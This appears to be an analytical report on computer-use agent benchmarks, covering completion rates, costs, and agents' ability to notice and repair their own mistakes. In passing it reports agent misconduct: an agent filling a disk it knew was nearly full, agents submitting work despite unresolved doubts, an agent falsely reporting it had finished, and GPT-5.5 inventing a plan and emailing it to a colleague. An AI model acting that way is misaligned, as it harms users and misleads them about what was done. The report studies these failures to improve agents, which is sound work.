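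About 65% of the workflows require at least two applications or services, and about 70% would take a skilled person more than an hour. Two people completed each workflow before the team accepted it, so people can do the work. Their results don't provide a human score, however, because they were also checking the task for faults.

A workflow has about 27 checkpoints on average, which carry different weights. Mengqi Yuan, who co-led the project, said in a September talk hosted by Snorkel AI that entering a name correctly might earn a little credit, while getting the information the whole task depends on right earns much more. The checkers examine only the machine's final state, so an agent can get an early step wrong and still earn credit for later ones.

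The team reports safety checks separately from the score, so an agent could complete a workflow and still do damage that the completion rate doesn't reflect. In one audio-mixing task, an agent noticed that the disk had only about 398 MB free, then downloaded 372 MB of files and filled it.

### The first results and what they cost

The table gives the June results at the highest reasoning setting tested for each model, with a limit of 500 steps. The last column is the cost per task divided by the completion rate, which estimates the cost of one finished workflow.

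| Model | Actions | Binary completion | Partial score | Cost per task | Cost per finished workflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Batched | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72.40 | About $350 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Batched | 18.2% | 48.9% | $33.60 | About $185 |
| GPT-5.5 | Batched | 13.0% | 49.5% | $25.50 | About $195 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Single | 8.3% | 41.5% | $22.30 | About $270 |
| MiniMax M3 | Single | 4.6% | 22.3% | $2.40 | About $50 |
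| Kimi K2.6 | Single | 4.6% | 22.1% | $6.60 | About $145 |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | Single | 2.8% | 21.5% | $3.80 | About $135 |

Opus 4.8 finished the most workflows, but each finished workflow cost nearly twice as much as with Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. MiniMax M3 looks cheapest by this measure, but it finished only five of 108 attempts, and someone would have to identify which five.

Extra effort raised partial scores more reliably than completion rates. Snorkel AI's leaderboard shows GPT-5.5 completing 13% of the *OSWorld 2.0* workflows whether it had 150, 300 or 500 steps. Opus 4.7 with single actions rose from 4.6% at 150 steps to 13.0% at 300, but completed only one more workflow at 500. A short step budget therefore explains little of these models' failure once they have 300 steps. Raising Sonnet 4.6 from medium to maximum thinking increased its partial score from 33.9% to 41.5%, but it finished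 one workflow fewer. On the long web tasks in *Odysseys*, by contrast, doubling the step limit greatly increased Opus 4.6's completion rate.

### Why partial credit doesn't add up to finished work

Suppose Opus 4.8 had a 54.8% chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints, independently of the others. It would pass all of them about once in 11 million attempts (0.548^27). In fact it completed about one workflow in five. To do that with independent checkpoints, it would have to pass each one about 94% of the time, and its partial score would also be about 94%.

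The passes must therefore be concentrated in particular workflows. One reason is that the workflows differ in difficulty. An agent that can't operate a design program will miss most of the checkpoints in a task that depends on it, but may do almost everything right in a spreadsheet. One mistake can also spoil several checkpoints, as when a wrong amount from the Airbnb receipt makes the claim's total wrong. The two overall scores can't show how much each cause matters.

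Opus 4.8 earned an average of 43% of the credit on the workflows it didn't complete. Completed workflows earn full credit, so they account for 20.6 of its 54.8 points, and the other 34.2 points are spread over the remaining 79.4% of workflows. A typical failure in June was therefore not close to finished. Hu and colleagues describe agents as finishing most of a task and failing on a few steps. That description fits the best run on the September leaderboard better, but even there, unfinished workflows earned only about 60% of the credit on average.

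Binary completion is also very sensitive to faulty checkers. If each checkpoint had a 1% chance of rejecting correct work, an agent that did everything right would still fail about 24% of workflows with 27 checkpoints. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Qian, 2026) audited 150 failed runs on five other tests and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong. Most of the errors came from checkers that rejected acceptable work, and the rest from broken tasks.

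Similar scoring errors may affect *OSWorld 2.0*, which marks about 40% of the runs by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 as possibly affected by a mismatch between what the agent did and what the test recorded, for example because a login session had expired. The true completion rates could be somewhat higher than the published ones, but faulty scoring is unlikely to explain most of the failures, because most of the two models' runs also ended with some exact detail wrong.

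### Completion by length

*OSWorld 2.0* combines two annotators' estimates of how long each workflow would take a skilled person. The table shows how many workflows four models completed in each range of estimated times.

| Estimated human time | Workflows | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 24.0% | 20.0% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
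| 45 to 90 minutes | 21 | 19.0% | 19.0% | 14.3% | 9.5% |
| 90 to 137 minutes | 24 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| 137 to 163 minutes | 21 | 4.8% | 5.0% | 9.5% | 0% |
| 163 minutes or more | 17 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last row covers only 17 workflows, so its zeros are not conclusive. An agent with a 10% chance of completing each workflow would still complete none of them about one time in six. The result is more convincing because all four models scored zero, but they attempted the same workflows, some of which may be hard for reasons other than length. The times are also rough, because the annotators chose from broad ranges such as two to five hours.

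As workflows get longer, completion falls more slowly at first than it would if agents had the same risk of making a fatal mistake every minute. If GPT-5.5 completed 24% of half-hour tasks and its risk per minute stayed the same, it would complete about 0.3% of two-hour tasks (0.24 to the power 4). It completed 16.7% of tasks between 90 and 137 minutes long. Many of its failures on short workflows must therefore have little to do with length. Something also makes completion drop sharply after about 137 minutes.

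*OSWorld 2.0* reports that how long a task takes people predicts how much effort agents spend on it better than it predicts whether they succeed. Agents averaged 150 steps or fewer on 21% of the tasks that people finish within half an hour, but on none of those that take people over two hours. The link with success is weaker because some quick tasks require precise timing or a careful look at an image. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, had found that success on software tasks depends mainly on how long the tasks take people. The *OSWorld 2.0* results suggest that this applies only partly to general computer work.

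### How agents lose track of the task

Agents often drop requirements they have already read. On the expense claim, Opus 4.7 carried much of the evidence through a long series of screens, but submitted the form with wrong details for the daily allowance and the attachments. Yuan attributes many such slips to memory. An agent may read a number in the first few steps and have it wrong by step 300, so it can handle the hardest part of a workflow and still get a simple entry wrong.

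Agents also miss information that arrives later, as in the purchase-order task. On the ten workflows with such changes, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 both earned partial scores of about 45 to 46%, about four points below their overall averages. Missing a message may lower an agent's partial score only slightly, but it can still make the task impossible to finish.

Sometimes the necessary information isn't on the computer, and the agent guesses or carries on without it. In Task 024, the user wants to apply for a document needed for an American exchange visa. The programme costs $18,000, but the financial certificate on file shows only $12,000. The agent should stop, explain the shortfall and ask for a new certificate. It should then check the new certificate too, because its metadata contains suspicious inconsistencies. The weaker agents submitted the incomplete application. On the six workflows that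 test whether an agent asks when it should, Opus 4.7 had a partial score of 52.0%, compared with 43.1% for GPT-5.5.

The most common of these problems is submitting work too early. The team found that GPT-5.5 did this in 83% of its runs and Opus 4.7 in 80%. A run counted if the agent stopped with important work left, with an unresolved doubt, or without checking the result enough. Checking made up only about 10% of the agents' activity, and repairing mistakes even less.

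The team concludes that agents can already click and write code well enough, and that they fail mainly because they lose track of the task. Qian's audit supports this, since planning and checking failures outnumbered errors in locating and operating controls on the five other tests. Opus 4.7 is a partial exception because it often had trouble reading the screen. One run can have several labels, so the labels show how common each problem was but not which one made the agent fail.

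OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra is better at keeping track of earlier requirements when the user adds new ones, and at asking questions when the answer could change the outcome. In OpenAI's coding product, it can also keep notes and search earlier parts of a session that no longer fit in its working memory. These improvements address the failures found in June. But OpenAI published only a partial score for Astra on *OSWorld 2.0*, which doesn't show whether these improvements helped it finish more workflows.

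### Higher scores under changing conditions

The team released a new version of the test in August that changed the tasks and grading. Developers have since reported results on different versions and subsets, which makes it hard to measure progress. The table combines Snorkel AI's leaderboard, a tracker by Steel.dev and Anthropic's figures as reproduced by Vellum.

| System | Who ran it | Conditions | Binary completion | Partial score |
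|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | *OSWorld 2.0* team | June version, 500 steps, batched actions | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI | 500 steps, batched actions | 27.3% | 62.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI | 500 steps, batched actions | 31.4% | 68.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Not stated on the leaderboard | Batched actions | 44.3% | 77.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | August version with modified tasks and grading, 500 steps | 41.7% | 77.9% |
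| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | August version, Meta's own harness | 32.0% | 66.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | August version, offline tasks only, best result at any effort | Not published | 72.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | August version, offline tasks only, best of three runs | Not listed | 69.2% |

The clearest sign of progress comes from Snorkel AI's run of *OSWorld 2.0*, in which Opus 4.8 scored 20.6% and Opus 5 scored 31.4%. Both models used maximum reasoning effort, batched actions and the same step limit. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 is dated 24 July, four weeks after the test's release. Snorkel AI helped develop the test, so it isn't fully independent, but it doesn't sell either model.

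The 44.3% that led the leaderboard in September is harder to interpret. Snorkel AI lists two runs of Opus 5 at each of five effort settings and doesn't explain why the two at maximum effort differ by 13 points. The exact score, 44.33%, also doesn't correspond to a whole number of workflows out of 108, so it may leave some out or average several attempts.

A different version of the test may account for part of the gap. Anthropic reported a partial score of 70.6% for Opus 5 at launch and 75.4% in its September comparison, which used the August version. Fable 5's score rose from 66.1% to 72.9% over the same period. Neither model had changed, so these gains of five to seven points came from the test and its settings. In the September comparison, Fable 5 completed 36.1% of the workflows, Opus 5 39.6% and Fable 5.1 41.7%. Anthropic says both Fable models scored zero on some tasks because its safeguards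 intervened, which may help explain why Opus 5 scored higher than Fable 5.

The ranking also depends on the score used. Epoch AI charts binary completion, while Steel.dev ranks systems by partial score because partial scores separate them more clearly. Simular's agent, Sai, earned a higher partial score than Opus 5 in Snorkel AI's run (73.0% against 68.3%) but completed fewer workflows (28.25% against 31.4%). Simular puts Sai's cost at $15.70 per task, or about $56 per finished workflow, which is less than a third of the figure for the cheapest of the three leading June systems.

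Few new results followed in the autumn. By late November, Steel.dev had added Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, neither of which beat Astra. GPT-6.1 Sol earned a partial score of 70.5% on the offline tasks. On 5 December, Opus 5 still led Snorkel AI's leaderboard with the same 44.3%. The leaderboard has no entry for Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, although both lead on Snorkel AI's page for Agents' Last Exam. The record on *OSWorld 2.0* has probably stayed the same because nobody has published a result for the newest models, and their scores on Agents' Last Exam suggest that they would do better.

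### What the speed of the rise means for each side

Steelman Labs had cited the 20.6% completion rate in July, and within weeks Opus 5 raised it by about half under similar conditions. This improvement shows that the June result was not a limit on what this kind of agent can do, though even the best run still leaves more than half of the workflows unfinished.

Those who see a general skill can't treat the whole rise as evidence for it either. The team published the tasks, the checkers, the code for all 31 websites and a set of example runs, so any developer could practise on the test or build close imitations of it. The team warns that agents may learn to exploit quirks of its websites. Opus 5's gain is better evidence of broad improvement than later gains, because Anthropic probably had too little time after the test's release to train extensively on it.

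It is also unclear whether newer models have improved on the longest workflows, because the leaderboards give only one overall score per run. An agent could complete 44% of the test without finishing any of the 17 workflows on which all four models scored zero in June.

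## Whether agents notice and repair their own mistakes

A long workflow gives an agent more chances to make a mistake that ruins the result. The table shows how often an agent would succeed if each step carried a 1% chance of such a mistake. It compares a task of 30 steps, roughly the average on OSWorld, with one of 318 steps, Claude Opus 4.7's average on *OSWorld 2.0* with single actions.

| Share of mistakes repaired | Success over 30 steps | Success over 318 steps |
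|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 4% |
| Half | 86% | 20% |
| Nine in ten | 97% | 73% |

The formula for an agent's chance of completing a task is (1 − *p*(1 − *r*)) to the power *n*, where *p* is the chance of a mistake at each step, *r* is the share of mistakes repaired and *n* is the number of steps. It assumes that every step is equally risky, that mistakes are independent and that any unrepaired mistake causes the task to fail. It also assumes that a repair undoes all the damage without using extra steps or causing new mistakes. Repairing half of the mistakes has the same effect in this formula as making half as many, so the formula gives no reason to prefer better repair to better accuracy.

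Opus 4.7's scores fit this simple model well. If a task takes 30 steps, its 82.8% on OSWorld-Verified implies a fatal, unrepaired mistake on about 0.6% of steps. Its 13.9% on *OSWorld 2.0*, at 318 steps, implies about the same rate. The match may be a coincidence, because completion within *OSWorld 2.0* did not fall with task length as a constant risk would predict, and 30 steps is a general average for the older test, not a measurement of Opus 4.7.

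### How much effort agents spend on correction

*OSWorld 2.0* reports that every model spent less than 7% of its activity on recovery and repair combined. Opus 4.7 spent under 2% on recovery and about 3% on repair, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 spent close to 3% on each. The paper concludes that more self-monitoring and repair would bring large gains on long tasks.

That may be right, but a small share of effort spent on correction doesn't prove that agents neglect their mistakes. Seven per cent of a 318-step run is about 22 steps, and undoing a wrong edit can take one keystroke. An agent that made few mistakes and fixed them quickly would also spend little time correcting them.

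Other labels from the same runs show unproductive repeated retries, resets or redundant checks in 91% of Opus 4.7's runs and 57% of GPT-5.5's. Agents evidently do try to get out of trouble, even if these attempts take up little of the run. GPT-5.5 assigned these labels too, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

In the same study, agents sometimes noticed a problem and submitted the work anyway. In the purchase-order task, they often failed to fully correct an early decision that had become part of their plan, even when later messages contradicted it.

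### Taking over after a mistake

Hu and colleagues measured repair separately from overall success by putting agents in situations where something had already gone wrong. They built long workflows by joining tasks, typically three, from MyPCBench, the test with a fictional office manager's computer, so that one task's result became an input to the next. They ran each workflow correctly in advance and recorded the right value at every point, which let them trace a failed run back to its first uncorrected mistake.

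One workflow involves ordering trophies for an office awards ceremony. A document lists ten award categories, but the agent EvoCUA-32B counted nine and ordered nine trophies. An agent that takes over right after the miscount only has to change a number, while one that takes over after the order has gone through would have to cancel it or buy another trophy.

The test contains 2,250 such states, drawn from 619 failed runs by six agents on 100 workflows. The researchers replayed each run up to a point 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 steps after the root cause, the earliest fatal mistake that the agent never undid. They first repaired any unrelated mistakes, so each state contained only one. The agent being tested then received the task and the recorded history, presented as its own, with no warning of the mistake. It could take up to 100 more steps.

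In the table, each agent takes over from its own failed runs. The ranges cover the six takeover points. The last column gives the agents' success on the original, shorter MyPCBench tasks from a clean start, also within three tries.

| Agent | Mistakes noticed | Tasks finished in any of three tries | Short tasks finished from a clean start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16.2–32.3% | 18.9–25.5% | 85.0% |
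| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.8–44.0% | 0–7.7% | 68.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 7.8–18.5% | 7.4–23.1% | 66.9% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 21.8–32.7% | 2.3–6.4% | 18.1% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 14.3–25.8% | 0–1.2% | 9.2% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 14.1–26.1% | 0–0.9% | 5.1% |

No agent noticed more than 44.0% of its mistakes or finished more than 25.5% of the tasks at any takeover point. GPT-5.5 still earned 55% to 69% of the available credit, so it often did much of the remaining work without correcting the result.

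These rates can't be used in the compounding formula as the share of mistakes that agents repair. The test draws only on failed runs and leaves out every mistake that an agent corrected, so it measures how agents handle the mistakes they are worst at catching. If an agent makes 100 mistakes, fixes 80 immediately and later notices 6 of the other 20, it scores 30% on this kind of test, although it has noticed 86 of its 100 mistakes.

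The comparison with clean starts also exaggerates the harm from an inherited mistake. If GPT-5.5 had an 85% chance of completing each of three joined tasks, and the outcomes were independent, it would finish only 61% of the workflows even without inheriting a mistake. The agent had also already failed the workflows in the test, so they are probably harder for it than average. A fairer comparison would run each agent on the same failed workflows from the beginning.

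An agent that performs well from a clean start may still miss its own mistakes. Kimi-K3 completed 66.9% of the short tasks but noticed at most 18.5% of its own mistakes, while OpenCUA-72B completed 5.1% and noticed up to 26.1%. These detection rates aren't directly comparable because each agent inherited different mistakes. A capable agent may catch its obvious mistakes during the original run, leaving only subtle ones for the test. But at least some of the mistakes Kimi-K3 missed were detectable, since a smaller model trained on recoveries noticed more of Kimi-K3's mistakes than Kimi-K3 did at four of the six takeover points.

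The figures for the strongest models rest on few cases. Only 69 of the 2,250 states come from GPT-5.5 and 139 from Opus 4.8, while the three open models at the bottom of the table account for 83%. Opus 4.8's best completion rate, 7.7%, matches one success in 13. Its 44.0% rate for noticing mistakes is also uncertain because it averaged only about 23 states per takeover point.

The automatic judge also seems slightly too strict. On 80 tasks that people also graded, the judge passed 18.8% and the human graders passed 25.0%. If the judge were equally strict with GPT-5.5, correcting for this would raise GPT-5.5's best result from 25.5% to about 34%, still far below its success rate from a clean start.

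### Mistakes that stay hidden

A mistake is hard to repair if nothing on the screen reveals it. Hu and colleagues had annotators mark the step at which each mistake first became evident. In 78.1% of cases, that step came at least three steps after the root cause, and the median delay was 17 steps. In 361 of the 602 runs where the mistake became evident, it did so only at the final step.

Kimi-K3 made one of these mistakes when the user asked for his usual order from the restaurant chain Sweetgreen. At step 3 it failed to open the order history, which would have shown the usual order. It carried on without that information, and the mistake became evident only at step 43, when it wrongly reported that it had finished.

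Some agents also miss evidence that is visible on the screen. EvoCUA-32B tried to type a command into a terminal, but the text never arrived. Although the terminal showed an empty prompt, the agent decided that the command was still running and waited 96 times in a row until it ran out of steps. It could have discovered this mistake from a single screenshot, whereas Kimi-K3 would have had to question an earlier assumption to find its own.

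The 17-step median probably overstates how long mistakes usually go unnoticed, because it leaves out wrong clicks that an agent saw and reversed on the next step. Still, delays this long cause trouble for an agent with limited memory. The agents in this test kept only their latest 20 screenshots, so by the last takeover point, 25 steps after the mistake, they could no longer see the screen where they had made it.

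Hu and colleagues suggest that this makes older mistakes easier to notice but harder to repair, because the symptoms accumulate while the cause drops out of view. When GPT-5.5 took over 25 steps after a mistake rather than 20, it noticed more mistakes (21.0%, up from 16.2%) but finished fewer tasks (18.9%, down from 25.5%). The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The number of states falls from 602 at the first takeover point to 231 at the last, because only mistakes that stayed hidden long enough remain, so later takeovers involve a different set of mistakes as well as older ones. GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K3 also finished more tasks at 20 steps than immediately after the mistake, which doesn't fit a steady decline.

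A test on shorter tasks found a clearer decline in success when models took over later. In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 1,216 test cases from failed OSWorld runs, which a model takes over up to five steps after the mistake. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-Plus finished 46.1% of tasks when it took over one step after the mistake, 36.9% after three steps and 33.5% after five. All the other models compared also did worse after five steps than after one.

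The paper reports 55.1% for Qwen3-VL-Plus at a delay of zero, but it is inconsistent about whether the takeover in this condition comes immediately after the wrong action or before it. The figure measures recovery only if the takeover comes after.

In this test, Qwen3-VL-Plus recognised 65.4% of the mistakes, well above the best result on Hu and colleagues' workflows. The tasks are shorter, and the cases come only from failed runs by many agents, so a model often has to judge another agent's work instead of its own. Bu and colleagues disclose that they work for Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models.

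### Noticing without repairing

Agents succeeded only slightly more often when they noticed a mistake. In tests by Hu and colleagues, the average success rate was 15.6% in runs where the agent recognised the inherited mistake and 12.2% in runs where it didn't. Agents often identified a problem but left the damage in place, or corrected one value but not everything that depended on it.

The 3.4-point gap may understate how much noticing matters. A language model judged whether the agent had noticed the mistake, using only the agent's first three pieces of reasoning after the takeover. An agent that discovered the mistake ten steps later, or corrected it without comment, counted as unaware. Unaware runs succeeded almost as often as aware ones, so some agents must have done one or the other, unless the final check missed the mistake.

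The two success rates are also hard to reconcile with the main results, because they were graded differently. A program that checks the final state produced the two rates, while the main results count a run as successful only if a language model passes it on every checklist item. Both rates count single attempts, yet they exceed the average rate of success in at least one of three attempts, which is about 7% across the six agents and takeover points. This would be impossible if all the figures came from the same grader. The comparison between aware and unaware runs is therefore more useful than either rate alone.

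Bu and colleagues found a similar gap between noticing and repairing. Adding a separate model, Jedi-7B, to find the places to click hardly changed how often GPT-5.1 recognised mistakes (34.6%, compared with 33.9% alone). But five steps after a mistake, the two models together finished 29.1% of tasks, compared with 11.2% for GPT-5.1 alone. Some of that difference probably comes from ordinary skill at the task, since an agent that clicks more accurately will also finish more of the remaining work.

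### Returning to an earlier state

Bang and colleagues studied a narrower skill, restoring the computer to its state before a mistake. They started with runs where an agent had completed a task on OSWorld or a similar Windows test. They replayed each run's actions three times and kept only the runs that succeeded every time, which excluded software that behaved unpredictably. They picked a point partway through each run as the state to restore, and told the same model to go off course from there, usually for one or five actions. They kept the case only if the resulting state failed the task's checker.

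Suppose an agent is formatting a spreadsheet and has selected the right column. The deliberate mistake might be switching to another sheet. To recover, the agent must return to the first sheet and select the column again. The researchers then replay the remaining steps of the original run, such as clicking the currency button and saving. If the agent selected the wrong column, the replay formats the wrong cells and the task fails.

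Replaying the actions can reveal damage that a screenshot doesn't show, such as a changed settings file. The researchers also required the recovered screen to match the target with a similarity score of at least 0.99. Human judges didn't always agree on what counts as restored. They gave the same verdict in 82% of cases, but their kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was only 0.45.

The table shows how often agents on short OSWorld cases returned to the target without being told to. The columns give the number of steps they had.

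| Model | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27.0% | 8.8% | 6.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.9% | 5.8% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 6.1% | 5.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 7.3% | 12.3% | 7.8% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 1.4% |

Bang and colleagues conclude that agents rarely try to recover by themselves, but the falling rates suggest that the test's scoring may explain part of the result. The test counts only a return to the old state as success. An agent that returns to the right sheet on its first step and continues with the formatting on its second has done what the user wants, but it no longer matches the old state. A person who adds a wrong row to a table will often delete it and carry on too. More steps give the agent more time to move past the old state.

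Explicitly telling agents to go back raised their success by an average of 17.86 points across the Linux and Windows tests. The generalist models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-9B, gained the most. Bang and colleagues suspect that specialist models gained less because extensive training on runs that only move forward had weakened their ability to go back.

Results varied for the two specialist models in the study. EvoCUA-32B returned successfully in at most 4.4% of short OSWorld cases across four settings, even with instructions, but in 14 to 20% of cases on the Windows test. UI-TARS-1.5-7B reached 27 to 32% on short OSWorld cases when it also received a summary of the target state. This was well above its unprompted rates, although the sets of cases were not exactly the same. With only two specialists, the effect of specialist training is hard to separate from other differences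 between the models.

The gains from instruction fit the view that generalist models have an ability they don't use. But the agent was told that it had to recover and shown a picture of the state to restore, and most versions of the instructions added a history or summary of earlier steps. The agent didn't have to discover the mistake or decide how far back to go. The gains therefore show that models can often return to an earlier state once someone else has diagnosed the problem. Hu and colleagues' agents usually failed because they didn't recognise the mistake.

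Warning agents that the earlier steps contain a serious error, without identifying it, would better test how much they can diagnose for themselves. Hu and colleagues wrote such a warning for their takeovers, but their published results cover only agents that didn't receive it.

### Whether going back raises the final score

An agent that has failed a task can save work by resuming from an earlier step instead of starting over. Bang and colleagues took 83 OSWorld runs that EvoCUA-32B had failed and restored the computer to an earlier point by replaying the agent's actions. With one or two further attempts, the agent solved more tasks from a restored state than from the beginning, but the advantage shrank as the number of attempts rose towards five. Even a randomly chosen earlier step worked better than a full restart, so part of the benefit came from keeping completed work rather than from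 locating the agent's mistake.

The researchers restored the state themselves in that experiment, then tested whether agents could do so during ordinary OSWorld tasks. A separate model, Qwen3.6-Plus, checked every step for mistakes and chose the point to return to. The agent had up to ten extra steps to reach it before continuing the task. The table shows the average of two runs and the reported spread.

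| Model | Without recovery | With recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3% ± 0.7 | 71.8% ± 1.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.8% ± 0.6 | 41.6% ± 4.1 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 17.3% ± 1.6 | 15.7% ± 0.7 |
| EvoCUA-32B | 54.9% ± 4.4 | 51.6% ± 2.5 |

The gains for Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.5-9B are no larger than the variation between runs, and neither are the losses for the two specialists. A separate experiment with three runs showed a clearer improvement, with one version of the method raising Qwen3.5-9B's score from 39.4% to 44.3%. But this was the best of four versions, and the average gain was only 2.1 points. These agents also had help from another model and extra steps for recovery, so even a real gain would not show that they had learned to catch their own mistakes.

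Repairing mistakes may help little on short tasks. By the compounding formula, repairing half of an agent's mistakes raises its success rate by only 12 percentage points over 30 steps but multiplies it by five over 318 steps. Bang and colleagues didn't test recovery on workflows that long, where agents would also have more chances to return to the wrong place.

An agent that fails to fully restore an earlier state can make new mistakes. In one task, an agent had to change a document's font to Times New Roman. After a failed attempt to restore the earlier state, a terminal window covered the screen and the font menu was no longer visible. The agent scrolled down to look for the font as if the menu were still open. EvoCUA-32B had so much trouble returning to earlier states that more recovery attempts tended to take it further off course.

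## Methods for building recovery into agents

In one of Hu and colleagues' failed runs, GPT-5.5 was asked to read a project document, summarise it and email a colleague called Toby for his approval. It never opened the document. It invented a work plan, a list of collaborators and a deadline of 26 June, and sent them to Toby. An agent that detected this mistake a minute later could write a better summary but could not unsend the email.

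### Why some actions can't be undone

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for undoing an action exactly. There must be a complete record of the earlier state, the agent must already have the authority to restore it, and no outside party can have seen, received or acted on the change. An email fails the third condition as soon as it arrives. Deleting the stored copy or restoring the sender's whole computer from a snapshot doesn't change what the recipient knows.

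*Task-State Governance* (2026) classifies an action as compensatable if a second action can offset it without erasing it, as when an agent sends a correction. It classifies completed payments and deleted account archives as irreversible.

Restoring even private files can be risky. If an agent edits a report, a colleague adds a paragraph, and the agent then restores its saved copy to undo its own edit, the colleague's paragraph disappears too. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests on small text files, merging the versions kept later work in a separate paragraph but left overlapping edits unresolved.

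Restoring an earlier state can also cause an agent to repeat an action. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that an agent returned to a point before a payment may issue a slightly different request and pay again. To prevent this, the system needs a record of outside effects that survives the restoration. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey offered any way to roll back.

### Carrying on, going back or starting again

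Suppose an agent is filling in a three-page booking form and notices on the second page that it chose the wrong date. The simplest response is reflection, in which the agent compares the screen with what it intended, works out what went wrong and continues from where it is, here by changing the date. Reflection requires no saved state, but the agent has to notice the mistake, which agents often fail to do. It must also find everything that depended on the wrong date, such as a seat reserved for that day.

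The browser's back function is quick, but it can lose typed text and the position on the page. It also doesn't reverse changes on the website's server, so a reservation may remain after the old page reappears. Desktop programs have no single equivalent. *PrecogUI* (2026) combines Back, Close and Home with a visual check that the agent has reached a stable earlier point, and restarts the task if it hasn't. In controlled tests where a restart was possible, between 69.7% and 73.1% of the runs that needed recovery resumed successfully.

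With reset and replay, the harness restores the starting state and repeats the recorded actions up to the last correct one. This brings back typed text as well as the page. It works only if the harness can reset the computer and the software responds the same way each time. Bang and colleagues point out that resets are often impossible on production websites. Replay also becomes slow on long tasks, and if one of the recorded actions sent an email, the replay sends it again.

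### Searching over several branches

An agent can also try several possibilities before committing to one. *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version for websites. The agent proposes up to five actions from a page, and the system explores the pages they lead to. GPT-4o scores each visited page 20 times, giving 1 if the task looks finished, 0.5 if the agent seems to be on the right track and 0 otherwise. The system averages these scores and continues from the most promising page. It moves between branches by resetting the environment and replaying earlier actions. After exploring at most 20 pages, it follows the best path it has found.

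Search raised a GPT-4o agent's success rate from 15.0% to 19.2% on WebArena, and from 18.9% to 26.4% on a related test whose tasks involve images. It could require up to 20 times as many model calls.

Much of the benefit of search depended on how pages were scored. On a sample of 200 tasks, the agent completed 24.5% without search, 28.5% with search using one GPT-4o judgment per page, and 37.0% using the average of 20 judgments. It completed 43.5% when the test's own answer checker replaced GPT-4o. Even perfect scoring left more than half of the tasks unsolved, partly because the agent could take at most five actions.

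This kind of search is unsafe if trying a branch means placing an order. *WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) therefore postpones actions that might change something permanently. It treats most buttons as risky before a click, then checks the browser's network traffic for requests that submit or delete data, which, unlike requests that only fetch data, have probably changed something. After a permanent change, it discards all earlier branches and continues searching from the current page. When it needs to go back, it first tries the return in a second tab and abandons the attempt if a page no longer matches its saved copy.

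WebOperator completed 54.6% of WebArena with GPT-4o, nearly three times Koh and colleagues' result, although the two agents differ in much more than how they backtrack. Its safeguards are also incomplete, because the first check relies on links usually being safe, and the network check can identify an email only after the agent has sent it.

### Using a separate checker

A checker is a second model, or a second prompt to the same model, that reviews the agent's work. If it reviews an action before the agent takes it, it can prevent irreversible mistakes. Before GPT-5.5 emailed Toby, a checker could have looked for evidence that the agent had opened the document. The latest screenshot alone would show a fluent, plausible email, so the checker needs the history of the run and, ideally, access to the original files.

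A simpler safeguard is to ask the user before any risky action, but this interrupts the user often. Waghmare and Sufi applied such a rule to 1,209 recorded harmless runs by agents that work through software tools. The rule would have paused the agents 1,904 times, about one and a half times per run. Asking before every action that changes data would have caused 1,895 pauses, so the more elaborate rule didn't reduce interruptions.

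### Training on corrected failures

The methods described so far add something around the model, but the model itself can also be trained on examples of mistakes and their repair. *GUI-Reflection* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) trained phone agents this way, with exercises in three skills: recognising whether an action worked, choosing another action to reverse it, and trying again after a known mistake.

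The team also created mistakes from recordings of successful runs. Sometimes a model rewrote the goal so that a recorded action became wrong, and sometimes the team inserted a useless action, such as scrolling down at the bottom of a page. Models then wrote the reasoning and the correction. Finally, the agent practised on live phone software and learned from corrections to its own first wrong step. The success rate on the harder tasks was 14.58% without the manufactured mistakes, 23.61% with them, and 34.72% when the corrections from live practice were added.

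These manufactured mistakes were obvious on the next screen, unlike many that agents make. Bu and colleagues instead collected mistakes from agents' own desktop runs. Their system returns to points in successful runs where the agent's next action is unreliable and looks for other ways the agent could fail. For failed runs, a model compares neighbouring attempts, identifies the likely mistake and writes advice, which an agent then uses to try to recover.

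Corrections of agents' mistakes improved a small model more than corrections of human mistakes. Trained on 100,000 examples from human demonstrations without corrections, the model scored 15.3% on OSWorld. Replacing a tenth of the examples with corrections raised the score to 16.1% when people had made the mistakes and to 18.8% when agents had. People who know the goal mostly make slips such as a wrong click, while agents more often plan badly or misjudge their progress.

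Training on too many correction examples can lower an agent's score. When all the training examples came from agents, the score peaked at 21.4% with a tenth of the examples devoted to correction. When that share was 30%, the score fell to 14.8%, lower than with no correction examples. Too many may teach a model to question correct work, and Bu and colleagues did see their trained agents spend steps on unnecessary reflection.

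### ReRail

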